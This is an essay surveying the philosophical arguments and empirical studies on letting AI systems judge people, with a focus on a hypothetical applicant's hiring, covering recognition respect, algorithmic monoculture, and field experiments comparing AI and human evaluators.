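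Philosophers disagree about the value of mercy. According to *Mercy in Context*, Jeffrie Murphy condemned it as a vice that comes from "morally dangerous sentimentality", and Dan Markel argued that it undermines fair dealing towards both victim and offender. Others, including Martha Nussbaum and Antony Duff, defend it. If the critics are right, being unable to show mercy does not make someone a worse judge.

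Mercy is also more awkward in hiring than in sentencing. A judge who takes a year off one prisoner's sentence does not add it to another's. The hospital has only one job, so if it appoints Ruth out of mercy, it denies the job to a better applicant, who never agreed to give it up.

### Recognition respect and moral weight

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), bases a different objection on recognition respect. Stephen Darwall, the philosopher who imagined the pension expert, introduced this term in 1977 to separate two kinds of respect. Appraisal respect is a good opinion of someone's character or achievements, and people can deserve more or less of it. Recognition respect is owed to everyone simply as a person, and we show it by giving proper weight to their personhood when we decide what to do. The recruiter can think poorly of Ruth's scheduling without denying her recognition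 respect, so rejecting her isn't disrespectful in itself.

Susienka argues that when the stakes are very high, as with a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, somebody must bear the moral weight of the decision. This means endorsing it as the right decision for this particular person, understanding what it will do to her life, and taking responsibility for it. Only a moral agent can do this, which in Susienka's view rules out AI, because it lacks self-consciousness and emotions and does not share our vulnerability. If an official only reports the AI's conclusion, nobody bears the weight, and the person does not get the respect she deserves even if every expert agrees with the decision.

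Susienka's complaint applies even when a machine makes no mistake, so it is different from the worry that there will be nobody to blame when one does. The complaint would also apply if a court used the same unbiased system for everyone, because no judge would have recognised any of them as an equal, even though the court would be treating them equally.

A court can give proper weight to the fact that a defendant is a person by hearing her side, giving reasons and allowing an appeal. Susienka goes beyond Darwall's idea by also requiring a certain state of mind in the person who decides, which includes facing the consequences and being moved by them. A critic can accept everything Darwall says about respect and still ask why the defendant is entitled to a judge in that state of mind.

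Susienka wants somebody who appreciates the stakes both to make a decision and to communicate it, but some of the discomfort her examples cause may come only from the communication. Suppose two hospitals correctly decide to stop treating a dying patient. In the first, software makes the decision, and a doctor who understands what it means explains it to the patient in person. In the second, a doctor makes the decision, and the patient learns of it from an automated text message. The second hospital seems to treat its patient worse.

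She also allows AI to advise. A doctor who considers the software's recommendation, agrees with it and makes it her own judgement does bear the weight. But whether busy people would do this depends on how human review works in practice.

### Officials who feel nothing

Many human officials don't feel the weight of their decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, Tamez and Symons cite Richard Posner, an American appeal judge who retired partly because he thought judges, especially his colleagues, often treated people without lawyers with disdain and were reluctant to help them.

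Susienka says that a life-changing decision about somebody else shouldn't leave us cold, and "so much the worse for us if it does". So the disdainful judge has failed at something that he, unlike a machine, could have done. That gives us a reason to criticise him or train him better, but it changes nothing for the people in his courtroom now. If a verdict is respectful only when the official bears its weight, those people get no more respect from him than they would from a machine.

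Susienka objects that statistical judgements treat people as "kinds" and insists, "I deserve a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me". But a prejudiced judge also treats people as kinds, and usually on worse evidence. Van Grunsven notes that people see some human lives less readily than others. Someone whose life officials tend to overlook might reasonably feel more respected by a system that counts only her record. Susienka accepts that people who have suffered biased treatment may prefer an AI judge, and would not stop them from having one.

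The contrast between individual and statistical judgement is also less sharp than she suggests. She writes that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case", but a patient who learns that 95% of people survive an operation has learned something relevant to his own. Even an attentive recruiter relies on generalisations. He counts Ruth's work on the boilers in her favour because people who do such work generally keep up their skills. Ruth can fairly demand that he also consider whether the generalisation fits her, and a model that reads her letter can do some of this checking.

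It is also unclear how much the person judged gains when a judge feels the weight of the decision. If a judge sentences a man to life and then lies awake all night, this may reflect well on the judge, but the man will probably never know. Susienka does think decision-makers benefit, and she worries that people who hand over these decisions will stop feeling responsible for their society. A judge who has to watch what a law does to someone has an occasion to ask whether the law is good. *Judge AI* (2026) makes a related argument that human judges should keep ultimate control because today's social consensus may later break down.

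We could check whether judges who feel the weight of their verdicts get bad laws changed, which would benefit later defendants too. But that benefit would not show that a correct verdict wronged the man who received it.

### The dignity of the judge's office

Tamez and Symons are more concerned with the judge than with the person being judged. They think that intrinsic dignity, the worth everyone has as a human being, is the wrong concept for assessing technology, because nothing can reduce it. AI can reduce social dignity, which is the standing that comes with a role. If a stranger spits near an appeal judge on her way to lunch without knowing who she is, he insults her as a person but doesn't reduce her dignity as a judge.

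Judges have this standing partly because they weigh arguments and give reasons. A judge who relies on a tool whose workings nobody can inspect becomes an overseer of its output, and may look passive for following it or irrational for rejecting it. Tamez and Symons fear that her reasoning will weaken and that the public will lose trust in the courts. They don't want to ban such tools, but they want them to explain their outputs and leave the final decision to the judge. They compare AI to a law clerk, but doubt that a machine can press a judge to think again as a respected colleague can.

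An obvious reply is that fairer sentences would be worth some loss of status for judges. Tamez and Symons answer that the benefits of current tools are too small to justify that loss, which leaves open whether larger benefits would. They also admit that it might sometimes be good for a role to lose its dignity, and a defendant would presumably agree if a less dignified court were less likely to imprison her wrongly.

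Tamez and Symons's emphasis on reasons also fits badly with role-reversibility. Juries are the best example of role-reversible judgement, but they deliberate in secret and usually give no reasons. Tamez and Symons tolerate this because we trust the procedure and know which people are responsible. Those are sensible grounds, but an institution could try to meet them with a machine by testing it openly and naming someone responsible for its decisions.

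Most of this argument doesn't apply to recruiters, who have never had much ceremonial dignity, but the part about reasons does. An applicant would respect a recruiter for giving reasons for a decision, and a recruiter who can tell Ruth only that the system gave her 48 points isn't doing that.

### A prisoner, an employee and an applicant

These arguments are about courts and medicine, and they weaken at different points as cases become more like a private employer's decisions. Role-reversibility and Susienka's argument both apply fully when a prisoner asks for parole, because the state is using its power over a citizen, his liberty is at stake, and their office gives the members of the parole board duties towards him.

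But mistakes also matter most here. Suppose a board keeps 30 of every 100 prisoners who could safely go home, and a machine would keep only 20. If we insist on the board, ten more people stay in prison so that all 100 can have a human consider their case. Susienka allows that AI might sometimes be the best option overall, and asks us to be honest about what we lose by using it. The ten prisoners would probably accept that loss. The case for the machine would be weaker if it were no more accurate than the board, or if its mistakes fell mainly on one racial group, as critics say of COMPAS.

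Now suppose the hospital hired Ruth and, five years later, is considering dismissing her for falsifying a maintenance record. The argument from democratic self-rule doesn't directly apply, because the hospital isn't governing her. But her income depends on the job, and her manager has duties to her that he doesn't have to a stranger, so Susienka's two limits, high stakes and an existing relationship, are both plausibly met. Role-reversibility also has some force, because the manager is presumably subject to the same disciplinary code, and Ruth would have good reason to object if he weren't. The hospital could also show mercy by giving her a final warning, and it would bear much of the burden itself.

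The accusation also matters, because dismissing Ruth for falsifying records means blaming her, and questions of standing arise most naturally about blame. If the hospital had to cut ten jobs and chose the ten people who had joined most recently, it would not be blaming them. Some employees would prefer that rule to a manager's opinion of who deserved to stay, even though the stakes are just as high.

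All these objections are weakest when applied to Ruth's first application. The hospital has no relationship with her beyond having invited applications, and *Judge AI* suggests that machines might decide even some legal disputes if the stakes are low and a human judge can review the result. Finding her unsuitable also doesn't blame her for anything. However, hiring is more role-reversible than most trials, because almost every recruiter has applied for jobs unsuccessfully and will probably do so again. Unlike a model, a recruiter therefore knows from experience what Ruth is facing. But role reversal matters in the original argument because citizens are supposed to be ruling themselves, and a hospital's choice of maintenance planner is not an act of self-rule.

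The equality argument for using machines is also weaker outside government. Sparks and Jayaram imagine a bank that uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan. If customers have no say in who runs the bank, can't contest the decision, and couldn't all accept the reasons for it, the algorithm only passes on the bankers' will. The same would be true of the hospital's model if Ruth had no way to challenge it, so the hospital can't defend the model merely by saying that the model has no will of its own.

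The stakes would be higher if most hospitals bought the same screening product. Ruth can apply elsewhere after a single rejection, but if every employer's software discounts marine certificates, she may be unable to work in her trade on land. Susienka's concern about high stakes would then start to apply, even though no single hospital had made a high-stakes decision about her or had an existing duty to her.

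## What a hiring decision is for

If the only purpose of a hiring decision is to predict who will do the job well, the hospital should leave it to whichever evaluator predicts best. Assessing Ruth would be like reading a blood test, where it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine does it as long as the result is right. But the hospital is also choosing someone's colleague and starting a relationship with the person it picks. Both might be reasons to keep people involved even if a model predicts better.

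### The interview puzzle

Bhargava and Assadi's *Hiring, Algorithms, and Choice* (2024) argues that prediction alone cannot justify job interviews, because they take too much time and money for how poorly they predict performance. According to figures from 2016 and 2017, American employers spent about eight days interviewing for each job and about $4,000 on each hire below executive level. In several fields, algorithms predict performance at least as well as interviewers do.

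Their solution is that interviews have another kind of value. They take it from the philosopher T.M. Scanlon, who gives three reasons to want an outcome to depend on your own choice:

- Instrumental: choosing makes you more likely to get what you want. A car buyer who picks the colour will probably like it more than one who gets a random colour.
- Representative: the outcome means something different because you chose it. A present for your partner matters partly because you picked it, even if your partner would have picked better.
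- Symbolic: making certain choices marks you as a competent adult. If a sleep specialist set your bedtime, you might sleep better, but you would feel that someone was treating you like a child.

A model that predicts better than people threatens only the instrumental value of letting people choose. If the maintenance team picks Ruth, their choice still reflects what they care about in a colleague. If teams in that line of work normally choose their colleagues, taking the choice away from this team may be demeaning.

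Bhargava and Assadi present this as one reason among others, and say that accuracy can outweigh it, perhaps when an airline is hiring pilots. The choice also doesn't have to involve an interview, because someone who chooses from work samples is still choosing. They suggest a possible compromise in which an algorithm does the first screening and a member of the organisation makes the final decision.

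### Whose choice it is

In a large organisation, the recruiter may work in another building and never meet the person he hires, so he doesn't seem to lose anything if a model chooses instead. Bhargava and Assadi reply that personnel staff are usually employees of the same organisation, and that future teammates and managers often conduct the final interviews. The first point doesn't help much, since sharing an employer with thousands of people is not much of a relationship. The second is better, but it means the value belongs to the maintenance team. If the team has no say now, they lose nothing when a model replaces the recruiter.

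Bhargava and Assadi accept that an employer who defers to a head-hunting firm gives up the same value as one who defers to an algorithm. This is consistent, but it makes the loss look fairly small, because few people object when an agency picks a hospital's staff. They also accept that the symbolic value depends on what people in a given workplace expect. If enough employers let software choose whom to hire, people will stop expecting to choose their colleagues and will no longer find it demeaning when they can't.

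The team gets this value from choosing, but the applicants it turns down may lose a job because of its tastes. The elite firms Lauren Rivera studied were expressing their tastes when they favoured applicants who shared their interviewers' hobbies. Scanlon points out that if a friend of yours is up for a job, you may prefer that the outcome not depend on you. A hospital is in a similar position with every applicant because patients depend on the result, so it has a reason to limit how far the choice expresses anyone's taste.

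A compromise can sacrifice little accuracy, though. Suppose a model gives five finalists between a 76% and an 80% chance of doing the job well. If the model is right, letting the team choose among them lowers the chance of a good hire by at most four percentage points, which may be worth it to let people pick the person they will work beside. Letting the team choose freely among all four hundred applicants could lower that chance far more. It would also add little to the value of the choice, since hardly anyone cares about personally rejecting hundreds of applicants.

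### Leaving out the human

A second argument concerns the relationship between employer and employee. Fritts and Cabrera, in *AI Recruitment Algorithms and the Dehumanization Problem*, start from a 2019 survey of 484 human resources professionals. Their most common ethical worry about hiring algorithms, ahead of bias, was that the algorithms would dehumanise recruitment.

"Dehumanise" can mean thinking of people as less than human, as the Nazis thought of their victims. That is always seriously wrong, but a hospital doesn't do it by buying screening software. The word can also mean taking people out of a process, which may be harmless, as when a robot vacuum cleaner does the floors. So Fritts and Cabrera need to explain what is wrong with taking people out of hiring in particular.

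They do so by looking at what makes a relationship the kind it is. Following the philosopher James Rachels, they hold that this depends partly on how people behave towards each other and what they tell each other. Ruth will tell the hospital things about her work that she wouldn't tell a neighbour, and withhold things she would tell a friend. In relationships between people, we also expect others to appreciate us as people do, rather than by adding up scores for separate pieces of data.

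Fritts and Cabrera take their account of what scores do from C. Thi Nguyen. In *How Twitter gamifies communication* (2021), Nguyen claims that Twitter makes conversation into something like a game. People talk for many reasons, such as to persuade or to make friends. Likes, retweets and follower counts offer a much clearer goal, and people who accept it start to want the points.

Fritts and Cabrera call values of this kind artificial because someone else supplies them and they are clearer than ordinary values. They argue that a hiring algorithm's values are also artificial, since a programmer supplies them and the algorithm weighs them precisely. When the algorithm replaces a recruiter, it brings those values into a relationship that used to depend on human ones.

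The paper's main example is a dancer who has trained since childhood to audition for the New York City Ballet. The judges run out of time, so an algorithm evaluates her instead, analysing film of her dancing and checking her family history for obesity and substance abuse. She may think her chances are now worse, because she knows how to appeal to people but not to software. Even if she wins the place, the victory may feel hollow, because she came out ahead on thousands of details without her dancing moving anyone.

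The example is persuasive partly because a ballet dancer's job is to move an audience. If the judges are in tears, the audience may be too, so the judges' reaction is good evidence of how well she will do. Someone who writes maintenance schedules doesn't need to move anyone. Fritts and Cabrera say that ballet differs from ordinary jobs only in degree, but the difference could still be large.

Fritts and Cabrera also don't show that algorithms harm the relationship. They cite a 2014 survey in which only half of American workers thought their employer was open with them, but this shows that trust was already low for reasons that had little to do with AI. They also concede that judges' capacity to be moved makes them open to prejudice. If the judges have recently had a bad experience with someone who looks like the dancer, the same performance may not move them. Fritts and Cabrera expect that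 employers will have to trade humanity against impartiality case by case, and suggest using algorithms only for screening as one option.

### Do scoring sheets have artificial values?

The scoring sheets that many human interviewers use seem to have the same features. Suppose the hospital's sheet gives 40% of the marks for finding faults, 30% for scheduling and 30% for communication. Ruth gets 9, 3 and 7 out of 10, for a total of 6.6, so she loses to someone who gets 7 for everything. The weights are perfectly clear and were supplied by the personnel department, so by Fritts and Cabrera's definition they are artificial values, even though a person applies them.

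They could accept this and object to scoring sheets too. But employers often use these sheets to treat applicants more equally, so the objection would apply to some of the fairer ways people hire. Or they could say that an interviewer can look at Ruth's 6.6, decide the weights are wrong, and say so. That is a real difference if the hospital allows it, but many employers wouldn't, because they use the sheet to keep evaluations consistent.

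Language models fit the description less well than scoring sheets do. Nobody writes weights of 40, 30 and 30 into a model, and the way it trades one quality against another may be as obscure as a judge's preference for one dancer's earnestness over another's. Developers shape which qualities a model rates highly, much as parents and teachers shape which ones a recruiter does. The artificial clarity mostly arises later, when the hospital asks the model for a mark out of 100 and sorts people by it.

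Nguyen's argument suggests a different worry, that scores change the people who use them. A recruiter who looks at scores all day may start to want high scorers instead of good planners, and applicants may start writing their CVs for the scorer. This could happen whether the scores come from a model or a paper sheet. Removing the scores would address the problem more directly than bringing in a human evaluator who also gives scores.

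### Telling your own story

Applicants also have an interest in controlling how they present themselves. Suppose an interviewer asks Ruth about teamwork, and she describes repairing a pump one night when most of the engine crew were ill. He remarks that she obviously likes working alone. She explains that the second engineer was talking her through the repair from his bunk. She can see how he has understood her story, so she can correct him, and they decide together what it shows.

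She can't do this if she records the same answer for software that scores her teamwork at 3.1. She doesn't know how the software interpreted the story, and the hospital may see only the score. The score also assumes that she has a fixed amount of teamwork and that any variation between occasions is error. That assumption is reasonable for how much weight she can lift. But she might be excellent in a crew of six at sea and awkward in a large office, and then the average would describe her badly in both places.

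This is a good objection to scoring people without letting them respond, but human evaluators do that too. A recruiter who reads Ruth's CV and rejects it in under a minute gives her no chance to correct him. With a language model, she could answer questions about what she meant, then read the model's summary and change it before anyone acts on it. Her control would still have limits, because an employer may need to know things she would prefer to leave out.

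The hospital could let applicants choose between a human and an AI interviewer, but this would not give them full control. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* explains that the choice itself gives the employer information, because applicants pick the interviewer they expect to impress more. If Ruth asks for a human, the hospital may wonder what she thinks an AI would find out about her.

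### One quirk and a whole market

An employer's evaluation of Ruth may also matter more because of what other employers do. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, first ask whether an arbitrary rejection wrongs the applicant. By "arbitrary" they mean that the rule behind it doesn't serve even the employer's own aims, as when a manager interviews only people with purple shoelaces. They conclude that such a rejection does not wrong the applicant. The manager will hire worse people, but he doesn't owe it to applicants to pursue his own aims efficiently.

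He can still wrong them in other ways, such as by breaking a promise or rejecting them because of their race. If the hospital advertises for a diploma "or equivalent" and then ignores every equivalent, Ruth might complain that she relied on the advertisement. Creel and Hellman are unsure how far such reliance binds an employer.

In their view, the situation changes when many employers use the same rule, because it can then exclude someone from much of the labour market. That harm is serious enough to need a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. Machine-learning systems can pick up arbitrary rules by accident. If the few graduates of one college in the training data happened to be bad employees, the system may reject everyone who went there. Competing products may learn the same arbitrary rule if their makers trained them on the same data.

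Suppose a group of qualified people all apply to the same four employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 30% of them. If the employers' errors are unrelated, the chance that all four reject a given person is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If all four employers use the same software, the chance is 30%.

| Wrongful rejections per person | People, with four unrelated quirks | People, with one shared quirk |
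|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 700 |
| One | 412 | 0 |
| Two | 265 | 0 |
| Three | 76 | 0 |
| All four | 8 | 300 |

(The middle column is rounded.) Both cases have 1,200 wrongful rejections, but the shared quirk shuts out 300 people instead of eight. No employer could discover this from its own records, because each rejects 300 people either way.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this pattern in real data, from about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company whose models score people on how they play online games. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. The models turned down 42% of applications on average, so if their decisions had been unrelated, we would expect roughly 3% of these people to get none. Some positions were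 stricter than others, but even allowing for this, more people were rejected from every position than chance would produce. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed a study in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. Total rejection was about as common as it would have been if the firms had decided independently.

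No applicant in the pymetrics data seems to have been bound to be rejected by every model. When the researchers had 495 models score 939 of the applicants, even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 models. But applicants would have had to apply for 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent. The study didn't measure how good the applicants were, so some of the agreement between models may have been correct. Pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so playing badly once could affect someone's applications for most of a year.

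Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that shared software does not reduce the number of jobs. If 1,000 people compete for 700 jobs, 300 will not get one, whether or not the employers share a ranking. Rejection by one employer also doesn't mean rejection by all of them, because the runner-up at the first may come top at the second once the winner has taken the first job. They also doubt that passing a screen is worth much to people who don't get the job.

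They are right about the total, since the table counts people who fail every screen, not the unemployed. But their reply works best when employers go down a ranking until they have filled every post. If the software has a fixed cut-off, Ruth does not move up when other applicants find work elsewhere.

It also matters whether the same people are left out each time. If the shared quirk concerns marine certificates, Ruth will be among the 300 this year and probably next year too. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm responds to new credentials, and that a set of different algorithms can also leave out the same people repeatedly. Ruth could get a diploma, but she would spend years meeting a requirement that doesn't help any employer.

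They find the objection about learning most compelling. A hospital can't see which of its rejections were wrong, and if every hospital rejects marine engineers, none of them can discover the mistake. In their simulations, people who always took the option that had looked best so far were more likely to miss the one that was actually best when they all shared information than when they learned in separate groups.

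The remedy is variety, as it is for officials who all have the same dispositions, and variety doesn't require human evaluators. Creel and Hellman propose keeping several models that perform about equally well and picking one at random for each decision. An employer would lose little by doing this, and an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects would have a chance with another. But a single hospital can only partly fix the problem, because it depends on what all the other hospitals are using.

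### What each argument protects

Fritts and Cabrera divide hiring into four stages, and the arguments bear on them quite differently:

- Sourcing means finding people who might apply. At this stage nobody is choosing a colleague, and the candidates have not yet said anything about themselves. Only the argument about scale applies, and it supports using varied search methods, not human searchers.
- Screening is where shared software does most harm, so the argument about scale is strongest here. Ruth's interest in presenting herself also supports letting her explain the blank years before the hospital rejects her, though a machine could ask.
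- Interviewing is where applicants most need to be able to correct a misunderstanding. If Fritts and Cabrera are right about the relationship, it is also where taking people out does most damage, especially in jobs like ballet.
- The final choice is what Bhargava and Assadi's account protects best, but it protects it for the people who will work with the new employee. It gives a distant personnel department little claim to decide.

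The case for keeping people is therefore strongest at the end of the hiring process. But the human resources professionals in the 2019 survey expected AI to play its largest part at the beginning, when most applicants are rejected. An employer could fully follow Bhargava and Assadi's compromise, having colleagues interview the finalists and choose among them, and Ruth might still be rejected before she spoke to any of those colleagues.

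## How human and machine evaluators perform in hiring

If software rejects Ruth before she has spoken to anyone, her loss depends partly on how well a person would have judged the same application. Psychologists were comparing experts with simple formulas decades before language models existed, and the formulas usually did at least as well. The evidence on current AI is more mixed, and people still made the decisions in the main field experiments.

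### Formulas against experts

In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) distinguish two ways of combining information about a person. In clinical judgement, someone considers the information, perhaps with colleagues, and forms an opinion. In mechanical judgement, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the result. If the hospital has a test score, an interview score and a reference for each applicant, the recruiter could read all three and form an overall impression, or the hospital could convert them to numbers and add them up with fixed weights.

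Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 17 studies that compared two ways of combining information about people: by formula and by human judgment. The studies used both methods on the same people and matched the information as closely as possible. Formulas predicted job performance more than 50% better than human judgment did.

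That figure compares correlations, so it doesn't mean 50% more correct decisions. Suppose the correlation between an evaluator's ratings and later performance rises from 0.30 to 0.45, and that ratings and performance both follow a bell curve. If half of the applicants are suitable and the hospital accepts the half with the higher ratings, the share of correct decisions rises from about 60% to about 65%. With 400 applicants, that is about 20 more correct decisions.

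Experts lose accuracy largely because they are inconsistent. The recruiter might hold a gap against Ruth in the morning and overlook the same gap in someone else's CV after lunch. Researchers can measure the effect by fitting a formula to an expert's past ratings. The formula contains only the expert's usual opinions about what matters, yet it generally predicts better than the expert because it applies them consistently. Kuncel and colleagues add that researchers who look for insight in experts' ratings that a formula has missed typically find very little or none.

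This is a problem for the view that good evaluation needs prudence, since a prudent evaluator is supposed to weigh the same fact differently in different cases. Experts do vary the weights, but on average this doesn't seem to improve their evaluations. We can learn little about rare cases from an average, though, and Kuncel and colleagues also say that people are good at collecting information and are worse than equations only at combining it. Phoning Ruth to ask about the gap was a way to collect information, and an equation would not have done it.

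The advantage of formulas is smaller in some other fields. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, reviewed studies of health and behaviour and found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially more accurate in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

How an interviewer collects information also matters. In 2022 the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues re-estimated how well common selection methods predict job performance. Structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers against set criteria, had the highest average correlation, at 0.42. Unstructured interviews averaged 0.19. A hospital could therefore improve its hiring a great deal without AI by asking every applicant the same questions and adding up the scores. Meijer, Neumann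 and colleagues (2020) say that practitioners seldom combine information mechanically, such as by adding up scores, despite robust evidence in favour of doing so.

Managers also tend to do badly when they overrule a test. Roy and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, which linked overruling a hiring test's recommendations to new hires leaving sooner. Overruling a test helps only if managers can identify enough of the cases in which it is wrong, and these managers apparently did not. Length of stay is an imperfect measure, though, because a manager might sensibly hire someone excellent who will move on after a year.

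Formulas beat experts mostly by being consistent, and an employer can't assume that a language model shares this advantage without testing it. Akhtar, who runs a company that sells assessments, describes modern AI hiring tools in *Can AI Replace Human Judgment in Hiring?* as a sophisticated form of mechanical prediction. That description suits a model that applies fixed weights, but it suits a general language model less well. A language model is an algorithm, but when it reads a whole CV and produces a mark, the process looks more like forming an overall impression, and the model may not weigh the same facts in the same way twice.

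### An AI interviewer with no authority

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports a field experiment with about 70,000 applicants for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. Working with a recruitment firm, the researchers randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent told applicants that it was an AI, used the same guide as the recruiters, and could ask follow-up questions. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills.

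A human recruiter reviewed every interview and test and made every hiring decision. The AI gathered evidence but gave no verdicts, so it held no evaluative authority. Its questions could still affect a verdict, just as Ruth's chances depend on whether anybody asks what she did for two years. But the experiment provides no direct evidence of what would happen if a machine made the decisions.

Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to receive an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be in it a month later. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the offer rates as 9.73% for these applicants and 8.70% for the others, or about ten extra offers per thousand applicants.

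Those percentages count everyone in each group, including people who never got an offer, so most of the gain in retention reflects the extra offers. Among people who accepted an offer, those from AI interviews were about 6% more likely to be employed after a month. Even so, the firm hired more people and they didn't leave sooner. The 2026 version adds that they were no less productive. This suggests that recruiters had been rejecting some people after human interviews who would have done fine. Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that about 60% of the firm's recruiters had expected AI interviews to be of lower quality.

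Jabarian and Henkel attribute the improvement to consistency. Recruiters conduct interviews in different ways, which makes the evidence harder to compare. The AI kept to the structure while responding to what each applicant said. However, the difference in coverage was modest. By the 2025 version's definition, 42% of the AI's interviews were comprehensive, compared with 39% of the recruiters'.

Another possible explanation is that some of the benefit came from separating the interviewer from the judge. Recruiters who interviewed someone themselves also evaluated that interview, but they took no part in the AI interviews they evaluated. After AI interviews, they gave higher interview scores but relied less on them and more on the language test. Separating the roles might spare the judge the misplaced confidence that interviewers tend to develop. A firm could get that benefit by having one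 recruiter conduct the interview and another evaluate it. The experiment didn't test this arrangement, so we can't tell how much of the gain required AI.

The results also may not hold for Ruth's application. The firm made an offer to anyone above a threshold, so better interviews could lead to more offers, but the hospital has only one post. Jabarian thinks current voice AI is probably best suited to structured jobs with many applicants. In the experiment, 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the agent had technical difficulties in 7% of cases. The firm had no part in the analysis, although Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position there after the study was complete.

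### Better shortlists, with wide margins of error

*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI interview helps recruiters choose a shortlist. The AI spent 30 to 40 minutes asking applicants for junior technical jobs about the required skills, set them a short coding task, and rated each skill. Although the AI evaluated applicants, a recruiter chose the shortlist, and a hiring manager made the final decision without knowing which method each applicant had come from.

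In one experiment, all 1,108 applicants completed the AI interview, and the researchers varied only whether the recruiter saw the report on it. Of the applicants shortlisted with the report, 46% passed the manager's interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. The gain of 17.5 percentage points has a standard error of 8.5, so the true gain could plausibly be from about 1 to 34 points.

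The other experiment built the AI interview into a live hiring process with 34,493 applicants, but the result depends on only 70 finalists. The manager passed 19 of the 35 from the AI process and 12 of the 35 from the ordinary one. The gain of 20 percentage points has a standard error of 11.8, so it is compatible with no effect. Adjusting for differences between the finalists made both estimates larger, but a difference of seven people is a weak basis for a hiring policy.

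The study also measured success by another interview. It did not track how successful applicants performed on the job, so the report may have helped recruiters find people who interview well. Two of the four authors are affiliated with micro1, the company that makes the AI interviewer.

Aka and colleagues used a larger set of micro1's past records to test how well a statistical model could tell people who had passed the manager's interview from people who had failed. For junior jobs, a model that used ordinary information such as a CV score could pick out the one who had passed from a pair 62% of the time, and adding the AI's ratings raised this to 79%. For other jobs, the figure rose from 78% to 86%. The ratings therefore improved predictions more for junior jobs, where ordinary information was less predictive. This suggests that an AI interview might help someone like Ruth, who is much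 better at repairing things than her CV would suggest.

However, three quarters of the people invited to the AI interview never completed it. Aka and colleagues estimate that applicants spent about 53 hours for each hour the interview saved recruiters. A person who applies for thirty jobs would notice that time, though an employer hardly does.

### Scoring the same interviews

Unlike the previous two experiments, *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) compares human and machine evaluations of the same people. The researchers advertised real technology jobs in the United States, asked applicants to record answers to standard questions, and had both a commercial AI tool and professional recruiters score 1,019 of these interviews on the same criteria. The recruiters watched or listened to the recordings, while the AI received only the transcripts and so had no information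 about applicants' faces, voices or manner.

About a year later, the researchers checked LinkedIn to see whether the applicants had found a new job or role, whether those without work had become employed, and how senior their positions were. The AI's scores generally predicted these outcomes at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores did.

The AI in this study was a scoring model trained on more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts, yet it predicted better than human evaluators. This resembles the older finding that a formula fitted to an expert's ratings predicts better than the expert. The recruiters had familiar weaknesses. Their scores, and how well those scores predicted, changed over the working day. An applicant's first answer influenced how they scored later ones, and they gave applicants similar scores, which made it harder to tell them apart.

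Finding a job elsewhere is a questionable measure of quality, though, because it mostly shows what other employers thought of someone. More than 60% of the hundred largest American companies used the same interview platform at the time, so the AI may partly have been predicting the preferences of employers who use similar software. If every hospital undervalued marine certificates, an evaluator who did the same would look accurate by this measure.

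The AI scored women and members of underrepresented racial minorities higher than the recruiters did. A shortlist based on its scores would have raised the share of women by over 10 percentage points and the share of people from those minorities by over 7. This difference alone does not show which evaluator was biased. The AI's better predictions count in its favour, but an evaluator can predict well overall and still misjudge one group.

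### Inconsistent language models

A tool built to score interviews may be much more reliable than a general language model asked to do the same. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026), an audit of nine models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, collected 4,600 ratings on ten common interview questions. The models were supposed to use a five-point scale, but their marks clustered so heavily that they were about as informative as marks on a two-point scale. The models were also unreliable when they rated the same material again. The recruiters in Avery and colleagues' experiment bunched their marks too, so language models seem to share a human weakness that the purpose-built tool largely avoided.

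Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* describes tests of two commercial recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in early 2026. The campaign group created ten identical job listings and submitted the same CV to each under a different name. The scores varied on both platforms, and on Talenteria they varied enough to decide whether a candidate was interviewed or rejected. A candidate whose score depends on which of ten identical listings she answers has good grounds for complaint, whether or not a machine can be virtuous.

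Both platforms also scored CVs written by ChatGPT above those written by people, even though the ChatGPT versions left out the names of employers and universities. Language models may give higher scores to text like their own. But Privacy International had ChatGPT write those CVs from the wording of the job advertisement, so the platforms may instead have given higher scores to CVs that repeated the advertisement. Testing a CV that a person had filled with the advertisement's phrases could separate the two explanations. Either way, an applicant who describes her work on ships in her own words is at a disadvantage.

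Roy and colleagues ran a more controlled test with 210 invented CVs for 14 jobs and four openly available models. They added or removed particular qualifications and checked whether the models' verdicts changed as they should. The order of presentation had a large effect. When comparing two CVs, the models picked the stronger one more often if it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time if it came first. An employer who knows about this problem can detect it by running every comparison in both orders.

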